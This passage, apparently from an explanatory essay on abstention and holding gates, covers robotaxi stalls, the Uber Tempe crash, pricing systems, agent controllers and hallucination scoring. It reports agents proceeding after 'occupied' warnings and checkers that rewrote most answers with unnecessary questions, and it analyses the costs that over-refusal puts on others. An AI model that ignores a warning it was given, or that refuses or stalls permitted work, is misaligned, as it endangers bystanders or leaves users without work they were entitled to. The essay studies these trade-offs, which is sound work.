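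Removing the old version of a fact requires recognizing that two sentences are about the same fact. A system that matched full names put the current fact first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time when later sentences used short forms such as a surname. Overwriting old versions also depends on facts arriving in the right order, just as sorting by date depends on correct time stamps.

As with scans of the cage, even a correct date doesn't show whether a fact still holds. Xiong and colleagues add that a recent record may lack authorization. Age is still useful as one input to p, unless the model combines it with a stronger but misleading input that outweighs it, as the rating counts did.

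### Checking before acting

If the confidence score can't be trusted, a gate can check the information instead, but something other than the score has to trigger the check. AMV-Guard ran no checks when it used the raw confidence recorded with each memory. An age limit, a change in version number or a high loss can trigger a check even when confidence is high.

Sun and He found that a checker built on GPT-5.5, which looked for outdated claims in an agent's draft answer, caught 88% of the outdated premises for direct questions and all of them for requests with a false premise. For open requests it caught only 38%, because a draft can rely on a fact without stating it. A weekend plan, for example, can depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning Seattle. Their method therefore also lists the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits each new value.

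This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE, but the full method also rewrote 80% of the answers in cases without a conflict, mostly by adding questions for the user. Reviewing models judged most of these questions unnecessary. A version that made only corrections rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3%. The equivalent for a gate would be to hold an action only when a recorded change affects it. This would avoid most needless holds but miss changes that nobody recorded.

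Xiong and colleagues' method used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as simpler methods. It gave no consistent benefit on a test in which the memory system already had explicit replacements for outdated facts. Both methods also check one record against another, so if somebody walks into the cage and no record shows it, only a new scan will.

A new scan is worth less if the agent may ignore the result. At p = 2%, a perfect check was worth 1.9 to the restart gate. If the agent restarts the press despite an "occupied" reading with probability r, the value falls to

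1.9 × (1 − r).

Liu and colleagues report that the rate at which agents went ahead after a warning, r, ranged from 29% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62% (MiniMax M2.5). At those rates, the check would be worth 1.35 and 0.72 respectively. Holding for an hour loses 1, so it would be worthwhile for Claude Opus 4.7 but not for MiniMax M2.5. A gate outside the model that always blocks the action on an "occupied" reading reduces r to zero and restores the check's full value of 1.9.

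## Whether holding is safe

The perfect check was worth 1.9 to the restart gate only because the press stood still while the check ran. Safety engineers object that a hold postpones only the proposed action, while the machine and everything around it carry on. Somebody has therefore chosen what happens during a hold, even if they didn't think of it as a choice. The default is to stand still when the proposed action is to start a press, but to keep driving when the proposed action is to brake.

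Let d be the expected loss from the default behaviour during the hold, separate from the loss c from the delay. At p = 2%, restarting at once has an expected loss of 2, and holding for a perfect check has an expected loss of 1.1 + d, so holding is better only if d is below 0.9. With an accident loss of 100, that means fewer than 9 accidents per 1,000 holds. A stationary press might exceed that rate if it is holding up a heavy die with a leaking hydraulic line.

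Switching off can be dangerous too. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes an October 2021 crash of a Pony.AI test car. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could flag a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

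### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that also defines the levels of driving automation.

Its meaning has shifted over time. In January 2020, the British standards body's definition, in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), was a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimized. By June of that year it was a "stable, stopped condition" that the vehicle reaches in order to reduce the risk of a crash. California made a similar change. Its older testing rules called for a "low-risk operating condition", but the January 2026 draft in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces this with a stable, stopped condition for trips that cannot or should not continue. (The DMV is the state's Department of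 Motor Vehicles.)

An inspector can check the newer wording more easily, because a car has either stopped or not. But a car stopped in the middle of an intersection arguably satisfies it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, as no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3 instead of level 4. Level 3 systems rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong, while level 4 systems must handle the problem themselves.

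In June, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafters prefer the term "mitigated risk condition". In that condition, according to proposed guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should have stopped completely with its parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible examples. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition but need not report reaching it in an unsafe place. The draft also doesn't define an unsafe place.

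California's April 2026 rules instead require manufacturers to report what happens after a car stops. According to the California State Assembly paper, this applies to every "vehicle immobilization", meaning a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Each report includes the length of the stop and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or stopped at the same time as others from the same company. Manufacturers must also describe how their systems reach a minimal risk condition.

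### One second in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

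| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
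| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it had no past movement from which to predict her path. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, so its default when it had the least information about her was to predict that she would stay where she was.

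The one second during which Uber's system suppressed braking was a hold in the sense used here. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the system could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car kept driving by default and covered about 19 meters. The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

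Removing the hold would not by itself have made the car brake hard. Uber had designed the system to brake fully after the one-second hold only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the collision was already unavoidable within the system's limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 meters left and needed about 27 to stop at 7 m/s².

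Braking at that rate from the start of the second would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With the system's limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have been about 35 mph. Slowing down would also have given the woman a little more time to get clear.

Volvo, which made the car, simulated what its factory-fitted emergency brakes would have done. Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

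The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

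The investigators accepted that a brief hold on action can be reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes, but they criticized Uber for also not letting the system brake to soften a crash. Uber later shortened the hold in stages, then removed it, and allowed full braking to reduce the force of an impact. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but it had also improved how the system classified and tracked objects, so this doesn't show that the old system could have done without the hold.

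The concern about false alarms was reasonable. The California State Assembly paper describes a federal investigation into Cruise, another robotaxi company, for needless hard braking that led to rear-end collisions. Regulators closed the investigation in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation of its plan from a person at a remote center. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

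This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Waymo acknowledged that the resulting delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars that froze mid-ride and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing. As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in groups.

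The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but not how often a car had to wait or for how long. When city supervisors asked in March 2026 how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, Waymo declined to answer. It also wouldn't disclose its ratio of cars to remote workers or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of that hearing, gives the city's figures. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

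The June California State Assembly paper gives a milder account, in which the cars completed their trips and returned to the depot. That can't be true of all of them if people had to retrieve 63, and the city's account is much more specific. The same paper notes that the DMV had learned of such stoppages only through social media and news reports, which is one reason for the new immobilization reports. Those reports will still miss some stoppages, because a car that waits 20 minutes for a confirmation and then drives off by itself doesn't meet the definition of an immobilization.

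Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. At the March hearing, it described extra training for the staff who answer emergency calls and a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

The state's utilities commission confirmed that it was looking into the stalls, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The California DMV's new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order robotaxis out of an area.

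Better information about power cuts didn't prevent the next jam, which had a different trigger. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on July 4, 2026, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) covers a letter from the mayor asking for statewide standards and citing reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

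### When many systems hold at once

A single robotaxi that waits a few seconds for an answer does almost no harm. The trouble in San Francisco arose because one event caused many cars to need an answer to the same question at the same time.

Suppose a fleet normally sends 600 requests an hour and has enough staff to answer 1,800, which seems generous. During a blackout the cars send 2,400 an hour. After one hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

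600 ÷ 1,800 = 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

After two hours the wait is 40 minutes, although demand exceeds capacity by only a third.

If the staff judge each case from a picture sent with the request, their answer is based on the intersection as it was 20 minutes earlier. An officer may have started directing traffic since then, so the car has to check again before it moves. If the staff look through the car's cameras live, their view is current, but the car has still been standing in the road for 20 minutes.

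A request also delays every request behind it. Suppose the blackout lasts an hour, after which demand falls back to 600 an hour. The staff then clear the backlog of 600 at a net rate of 1,200 an hour, which takes another 30 minutes. Over the whole hour and a half, the staff, working in parallel, answer 2,700 requests, or one every two seconds on average. One unnecessary request at the start therefore delays nearly 2,700 others by two seconds each, which adds about an hour and a half of waiting in total.

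The car that sent the request gets its answer almost immediately, but the request adds a total of an hour and a half to other cars' waiting. A gate that counts only its own delay would therefore assign almost no loss to asking. If each hour of waiting is a loss of 1, as in the restart example, a perfect check worth 1.9 still justifies the request. If the blackout lasts two hours, clearing the backlog takes another hour, and the same request adds three hours of waiting, a loss of 3 that exceeds the check's value.

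Stopped cars can also create new requests by blocking other cars. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the December jam, and suggested that staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that sorting and assigning requests poorly could have made the delays much longer than the shortage of staff alone would explain, or that the cars might have rejected the help. Smith was guessing from outside the company, but Waymo's later account confirms the backlog.

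Sorting requests by urgency helps the most important ones but leaves the staff 600 answers short in the first hour. Waymo's outage update reduces the number of questions, since one fact about a power cut can serve the whole fleet. But a mistake in the update also affects the whole fleet. For example, if the power has returned at some intersections, a car still needs to recognize a working signal there.

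### A wait with a rule for ending it

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) uses a driving simulation to measure the effect of abstaining when the default is to keep driving. Cars receive radio reports of hazards ahead, such as a flooded road, and must decide whether to take a detour. Some reports are false because a share of the cars, between 10% and 40% in most runs, are lying. The other cars can make honest mistakes.

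A car decides while it is between 250 and 325 meters from the reported hazard. At 50 km/h on a straight road, it crosses this zone in about five seconds. Each report gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = trust in the sender × closeness of the sender to the hazard × freshness of the report.

A report's freshness falls steadily to zero as it approaches its age limit. The car combines the weighted reports into a score for "hazard" and a score for "no hazard", and treats conflict between reports as missing evidence. It decides when one score exceeds the other by at least 0.10. Until then it abstains and checks again every second.

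If n reports agree and each has weight w, the lead is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. Suppose a sender with a trust of 0.8 is 225 meters from the hazard, where the closeness factor is 0.1, and its report is halfway to the age limit. The report's weight is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the car needs three such reports before it decides. A fresh report from a trusted car beside the hazard is enough by itself.

In 5.7% of the cases in which a car had received any report, it was still unsure when it left the zone. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three rules for these cases with an earlier system that never abstains:

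| What an unsure car does | Missed hazards | Needless detours |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its route | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Follows its best guess | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Takes the detour | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Earlier system, always decides | 13.5% | 13.3% |

When an unsure car kept its route, the new system missed more hazards than the earlier one, because the car did the same thing as if it had decided the road was clear. The measure engineers usually report would not have shown this, because it counts only wrong decisions and leaves out cases where an unsure car drives into a flood. With the best-guess rule, the new system did better on both kinds of error.

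The earlier system also calculated trust differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. A second comparison isolated it by giving both rules the same trust scores and method of combining reports. One rule required a decision as soon as a single report was available, while the other allowed waiting, followed by a best guess. Waiting let more evidence arrive, which reduced missed hazards from 10.6% to 9.5% and needless detours from 9.7% to 8.0%.

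The choice between the last two rules for unsure cars again depends on the losses. In 1,000 cases with a hazard and 1,000 without, switching from the best guess to the detour prevents 12 missed hazards and adds 43 needless detours. The switch is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless detour, which is certainly true for a flooded road but perhaps not for a slow lane.

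The simulation assumed that every message within range arrives. The new system also gave a high weight to liars who claimed to be right beside the hazard. When a quarter of the cars lied in this way, the best-guess rule missed 12.7% of hazards, compared with 11.6% for the earlier system.

### Where a stable stop exists

Those who favor holding can reply that these cases involve moving vehicles, or cars that stopped somewhere they shouldn't have. A press behind a fence can usually stand still for an hour without endangering anyone. For such a machine, d is close to zero, and the loss from holding hardly depends on p. If the gate estimates p at 2% when it is really 9%, the expected loss of restarting at once rises from 2 to 9, while that of holding for a perfect check rises only from 1.1 to 1.45. When the gate's estimate is unreliable, this is a strong reason to make holding the default.

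Continuing to drive can also be the mistake, even for robotaxis. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The legal ground was an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026), which the DMV's January draft defines as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. The order is itself a hold with a stable default, in which the cars stay off the freeway while somebody investigates.

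A moving vehicle cannot come to a stable stop at once, but its designers can still choose a better default than carrying on. Uber's system could have started braking while it verified the hazard, then released the brakes if the alarm was false. Even with the limit on how quickly braking could increase, one second of braking would have slowed the car by about 6 mph. Braking at every false alarm would annoy passengers and sometimes endanger the car behind, so the case for this default depends on how common false alarms are.

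Parking is safer than waiting in a lane, and during the blackout Waymo eventually told its cars to park. A car could start looking for a parking place as soon as it sends a request, instead of waiting in place for the answer. But moving to a safer place is also an action, and it relies on its own assumptions. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the California State Assembly paper, the robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet.

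## What abstention has cost where it was measured

The penalty of 5 for refusing a restart is invented, and an operator who wants to estimate the loss from abstaining needs a real figure. Retail pricing is a promising place to look for one, because a firm that holds back a price change mostly just loses profit.

### Waiting to change a price

Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, tested a system that advises a manufacturer on its list prices. For each product, the system recommends a new price, waits, or proposes an experiment in which the manufacturer varies the price to learn how customers respond. It waits if any of its checks suggests that past sales can't support a reliable estimate of that response.

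Nobody can observe the best price of a real product, so the test used a simulated market with ten products. Cadahia Delgado wrote this market separately from the simulations behind the system's settings. The test covered 1,500 decisions per rule over 150 runs. A rule's loss is the profit missed by not charging the best price, as a percentage of the profit at the current price (both before fixed costs). A harmful move is a price change that left the manufacturer worse off than no change.

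| Rule | Loss | Harmful moves per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the price | 6.4% | 0 |
| Always change it | 2.7% | 35.7 |
| The system | 5.6% | 3.6 |
| Act at random, as often as the system | 5.9% | 5.0 |
| Ideal rule: wait only when acting would do harm | 0.8% | 0 |

The system prevented nine in ten harmful moves, but it acted in only 14% of decisions and lost twice as much profit as always acting would have. It acted slightly less often when the data could support a good estimate (13% of 602 decisions) than when they could not (15%). The system also had the option to experiment, but in a separate run only 2 of 89 abstentions qualified for an experiment.

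### Random abstention as a yardstick

A gate that acts less often does less harm, even if it chooses at random. The very careful restart gate in the first example acted on 600 of 1,000 requests and caused 1 accident, instead of the 20 that acting on all of them would cause. A gate that picked 600 requests at random would cause 12 on average. So the careful gate avoided 19 accidents, 8 by acting less often and 11 by choosing well.

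The comparison works only if the random gate has the same coverage as the gate being tested. With lower coverage, the random gate could cause less harm than almost any other gate by acting on fewer cases. At equal coverage, the gates differ only in which cases they act on, so the comparison measures how well a gate chooses those cases.

A gate that acted at random in 14% of the pricing decisions would cause 14% of the 35.7 harmful moves per 100 decisions, or 5.0. The system avoided 32.1 harmful moves per 100 decisions, 30.7 by acting less and only 1.4 by choosing well when to act. The 1.4 is uncertain because the interval for the difference included zero in two of the three versions of this market.

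The same test works for profit. Let q be the share of cases in which a gate acts. Let G₁ be the average gain from acting in those cases, and G₀ the average gain that acting would have brought in the rest. The gate earns q·G₁ per case, while a random gate earns q times the overall average, q·G₁ + (1 − q)·G₀. The difference is

q(1 − q)(G₁ − G₀).

For the pricing system, G₁ is about 5.7 points of profit and G₀ is 3.4, so its advantage over chance is 0.14 × 0.86 × 2.3, or about 0.3 points. The main problem is that G₀ is positive. If the system had waited in the right places, acting there would have lost money and G₀ would have been negative.

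AMV-Guard easily beats a random gate in ToolSandbox. It caused no harm at 44% coverage, while a random gate with the same coverage would have caused harm in about 29% of cases. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, against a competing method at equal coverage. Its program assesses whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and abstains on 51% of cases. The program's robustness score was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a simple combination of other detectors, a difference that chance could explain.

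### The price of a harmful move

Cadahia Delgado doesn't put a price on a harmful move beyond the profit it loses, but the results show how high that price would have to be. Compared with always acting, the system gave up 2.9 points of profit and avoided 0.321 harmful moves per decision. It is worth having only if each harmful move brings a further loss, perhaps through annoyed retailers, of at least

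2.9 ÷ 0.321 = 9% of the product's profit.

In the study's first simulated market, the same system gave up 9.8 points and avoided 0.097 harmful moves per decision, so the break-even price per harmful move avoided is 101%. Even when gains and losses are both measured in money, this price differs elevenfold between two markets by the same author. In a variant of the first market where customers were 2.6 times as sensitive to price, the system lost 8.7%, compared with 12.7% for always acting.

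A short derivation shows why acting did so well elsewhere. Suppose profit falls with the square of the distance from the best price. If the best change is d and the system recommends m, the gain from acting is proportional to

d² − (d − m)² = m(2d − m).

For a price rise, this is positive whenever d is more than half of m. A recommended rise of 10% therefore pays if the best rise is above 5%, so a rough estimate is often good enough. Cadahia Delgado applied an averaged version of this condition to 38 groups of simulated products and correctly predicted whether acting paid in 37 of them. However, the condition came after the experiments and was checked against the records from those same experiments.

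Across 10,676 real price changes in a supermarket chain, sales changed by only 0.22 for each unit of change that the estimates forecast, and the forecasts were less accurate than assuming no response at all. This suggests that acting is riskier than the simulations indicate, although this slope is not the one in the condition.

### Eighteen rules for a software agent

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured a similar trade-off in ToolSandbox. At 1,036 points where an agent had a choice, they copied the state of the simulated phone and tried every permitted option. The agent could hold, by asking the user or looking something up, or act, by making a reversible or an irreversible change. After that one turn, the agent carried on as usual.

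They scored each outcome as

success − λ × (cost of the interactions) − η × (critical error),

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. The team chose a fixed cost for each kind of interaction and set both weights, λ and η, to 1. A critical error therefore cancels out one completed task, which seems far too cheap if the error is a payment to the wrong person. Halving or doubling η made no clear difference to the controller they trained, probably because all four options led to critical errors at similar rates, between 3% and 5%. Raising the cost of interactions did lower its score.

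The team then compared 18 rules for choosing an option, over 120 ways of splitting the tasks into training and test sets. The yardstick was the best single option for each test set, chosen in hindsight. These are seven of the results:

| Rule | Score relative to the best fixed option | Splits in which it did better |
|---|---|---|
| SURE-Act, the team's trained controller | +0.0092 | 93 |
| The model's stated confidence, weighed against costs | +0.0024 | 71 |
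| Several signals combined | +0.0023 | 78 |
| Always look something up | −0.0073 | 0 |
| Random choice | −0.0629 | 0 |
| Always ask the user | −0.1648 | 0 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.2104 | 0 |

The other 15 rules all did worse than the yardstick. Four of them always take the same option and so could never beat it, so it is fairer to say that three of the remaining 14 rules did. A perfect chooser would have gained 0.1107, and the best rule achieved about 8% of that gain.

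Even that gain may not hold outside these tasks. All 120 splits reshuffle the same 82 task families, and an interval for the gain that accounts for this includes zero. The controller gained nothing on 89 new families. The labels were also unstable. When the team repeated the labeling process, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. In this test, looking something up first was very hard to beat, while asking the user every time carried a large penalty.

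On complete tasks, the controller lowered the benchmark's overall score by 0.071 when it intervened throughout. When it returned control to the agent after proposing the same option three times in a row, the score rose by 0.034. Critical errors also became more common, so the higher score reflected more work done rather than greater safety.

### Charging for wrong answers

When nobody can measure how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, a test can set the penalty itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes this for tests of language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Under the proposal, each question includes a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

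If s is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of

s − (1 − s) × t/(1 − t) = (s − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive exactly when s is above t, which is Chow's rule again. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. At 80% confidence, a model should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. The 5% threshold for restarts corresponds to t = 0.95 and a penalty of 19 points.

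The paper acknowledges that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but considers this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It argues that a test with an arbitrary penalty is still fair if the model is told the penalty in advance. That is a good answer for exams, but factory operators still have to choose t.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried such scoring on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored below a program that always abstains. Newer models may do better.

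Moon tested 12 versions of small open models in November 2026 and found that the wording of the instructions affected abstention far more than the target did. At a target of t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The target also made little difference when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so errors in the models' own estimates of that likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

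A model can base its abstentions on confidence without following a stated target. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted when GPT-4o, an older model, would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other factors tested.

In October, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can make a model respond to the confidence target. It also explained why an earlier attempt had failed. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they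 are 1 and −9. After the division, both cases give +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have dominated the training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. This is clear progress, but still well short of the 90% target. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the model would lose an average of about 0.9 points per answer, so it would have done better to abstain on everything.

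### How the assumed cost changes the coverage

Moon also put the threshold outside the model. The external gate took the model's answer, asked the model whether it was correct, and converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers. It let the answer through only if this probability was above t. These are the averages for the 12 models:

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
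|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4% | 89% |

How much of the work the system should do depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a lost answer. It should do nearly half if the two are equally bad, but a sixth if a mistake is three times as bad.

Assuming the wrong penalty can lower the score substantially. If the true penalty is 3 and the operator assumes 1, the gate answers 46 of every 100 questions and loses about 7 points on these averages, when the right threshold would have earned about 5. If the true penalty is 1 and the operator assumes 3, the gate earns about 11 points instead of 19. In the restart example, a moderately wrong penalty still left the factory much better off than refusing everything. That result depends on having many clearly safe requests, and small models answering obscure questions have few.

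Errors in the probabilities also matter here. When Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on a harder one, the gate answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

The assumed penalty for mistakes also affects how much a good confidence estimate helps. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) rates estimates on a scale where 1 means trusting exactly the right outputs and 0 means trusting exactly the wrong ones. For calls to software tools, the models' raw confidence scored 0.28 when the penalty was light and 0.80 when it was heavy. An estimate based on the models' internal activity scored 0.90 with the light penalty and 0.88 with the heavy one. When the penalty is heavy enough, a gate can score well by trusting almost nothing, so even a poor estimate can look good.

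### Who pays for the lost work

None of these tests records who the lost work was for. The pricing study measures both loss and harm by the manufacturer's profit. In its first market, the best price was above the current one in 99.4% of decisions, so when the system waited, customers usually kept a lower price, which they would be unlikely to consider a loss.

A single threshold can treat people who are waiting for an action very unequally. Suppose a bank's gate refuses any payment with an estimated probability p of being bad above 5%, and 6% of payments are bad in each of two groups of 500. For long-standing customers, the bank uses its records to assign p = 26% to 100 payments and 1% to the other 400. The gate refuses the 100 and lets the rest through. New customers have no records, so each of their payments gets the average of 6%, and the gate refuses all of them. It stops 16% of the safe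 payments by long-standing customers and 100% of those by new ones, although the two groups are equally risky.

The pricing study found a milder version of this. The system waited on 81% of the decisions that the data could support when customers were least sensitive to price, and on 91% when they were most sensitive, because its cutoffs suited only one scale. Separate thresholds can even out errors between groups, but Salem and colleagues found that they can also greatly reduce coverage. Both findings concern products or questions, so they show how uneven abstention can arise but not how often it disadvantages particular groups of people.

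Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends abstention under uncertainty as a safeguard but warns that audits often mistake noise in small groups for unfairness. If a gate refuses 15% of requests regardless of who makes them, chance alone can easily produce from 2 to 10 refusals in a group of 40. An auditor therefore needs many more cases before concluding that a gate treats a small group differently.

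The operator, the user and bystanders can also bear different parts of the loss. The factory owner loses output from a refusal, while an accident mostly hurts the person in the cage. The table below uses the 1,000 restart requests from earlier and assumes the operator sets the threshold to minimize its own loss.

| What the operator bears | Threshold on p | Restarts | Operator's loss | Other people's loss | Total |
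|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5% | 850 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| All of each refusal, but 20 of each accident's 100 | 25% | 950 | 620 | 1,480 | 2,100 |
| All of each accident, but 1 of each refusal's 5 | 1% | 600 | 700 | 1,600 | 2,300 |

An operator acts too often if others bear most of the losses from its accidents, and too rarely if they bear most of the losses from its refusals. A bank is in the second position if it must refund a fraudulent payment but loses little when a customer's rent arrives late. Holds can also harm people who don't use the system. In San Francisco, for example, stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance.

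If the factory had to pay the full 100 for each accident, it would choose the 5% threshold without being told to. Making an operator pay for refusing safe requests is harder, because the people who made them often cannot prove they were safe.
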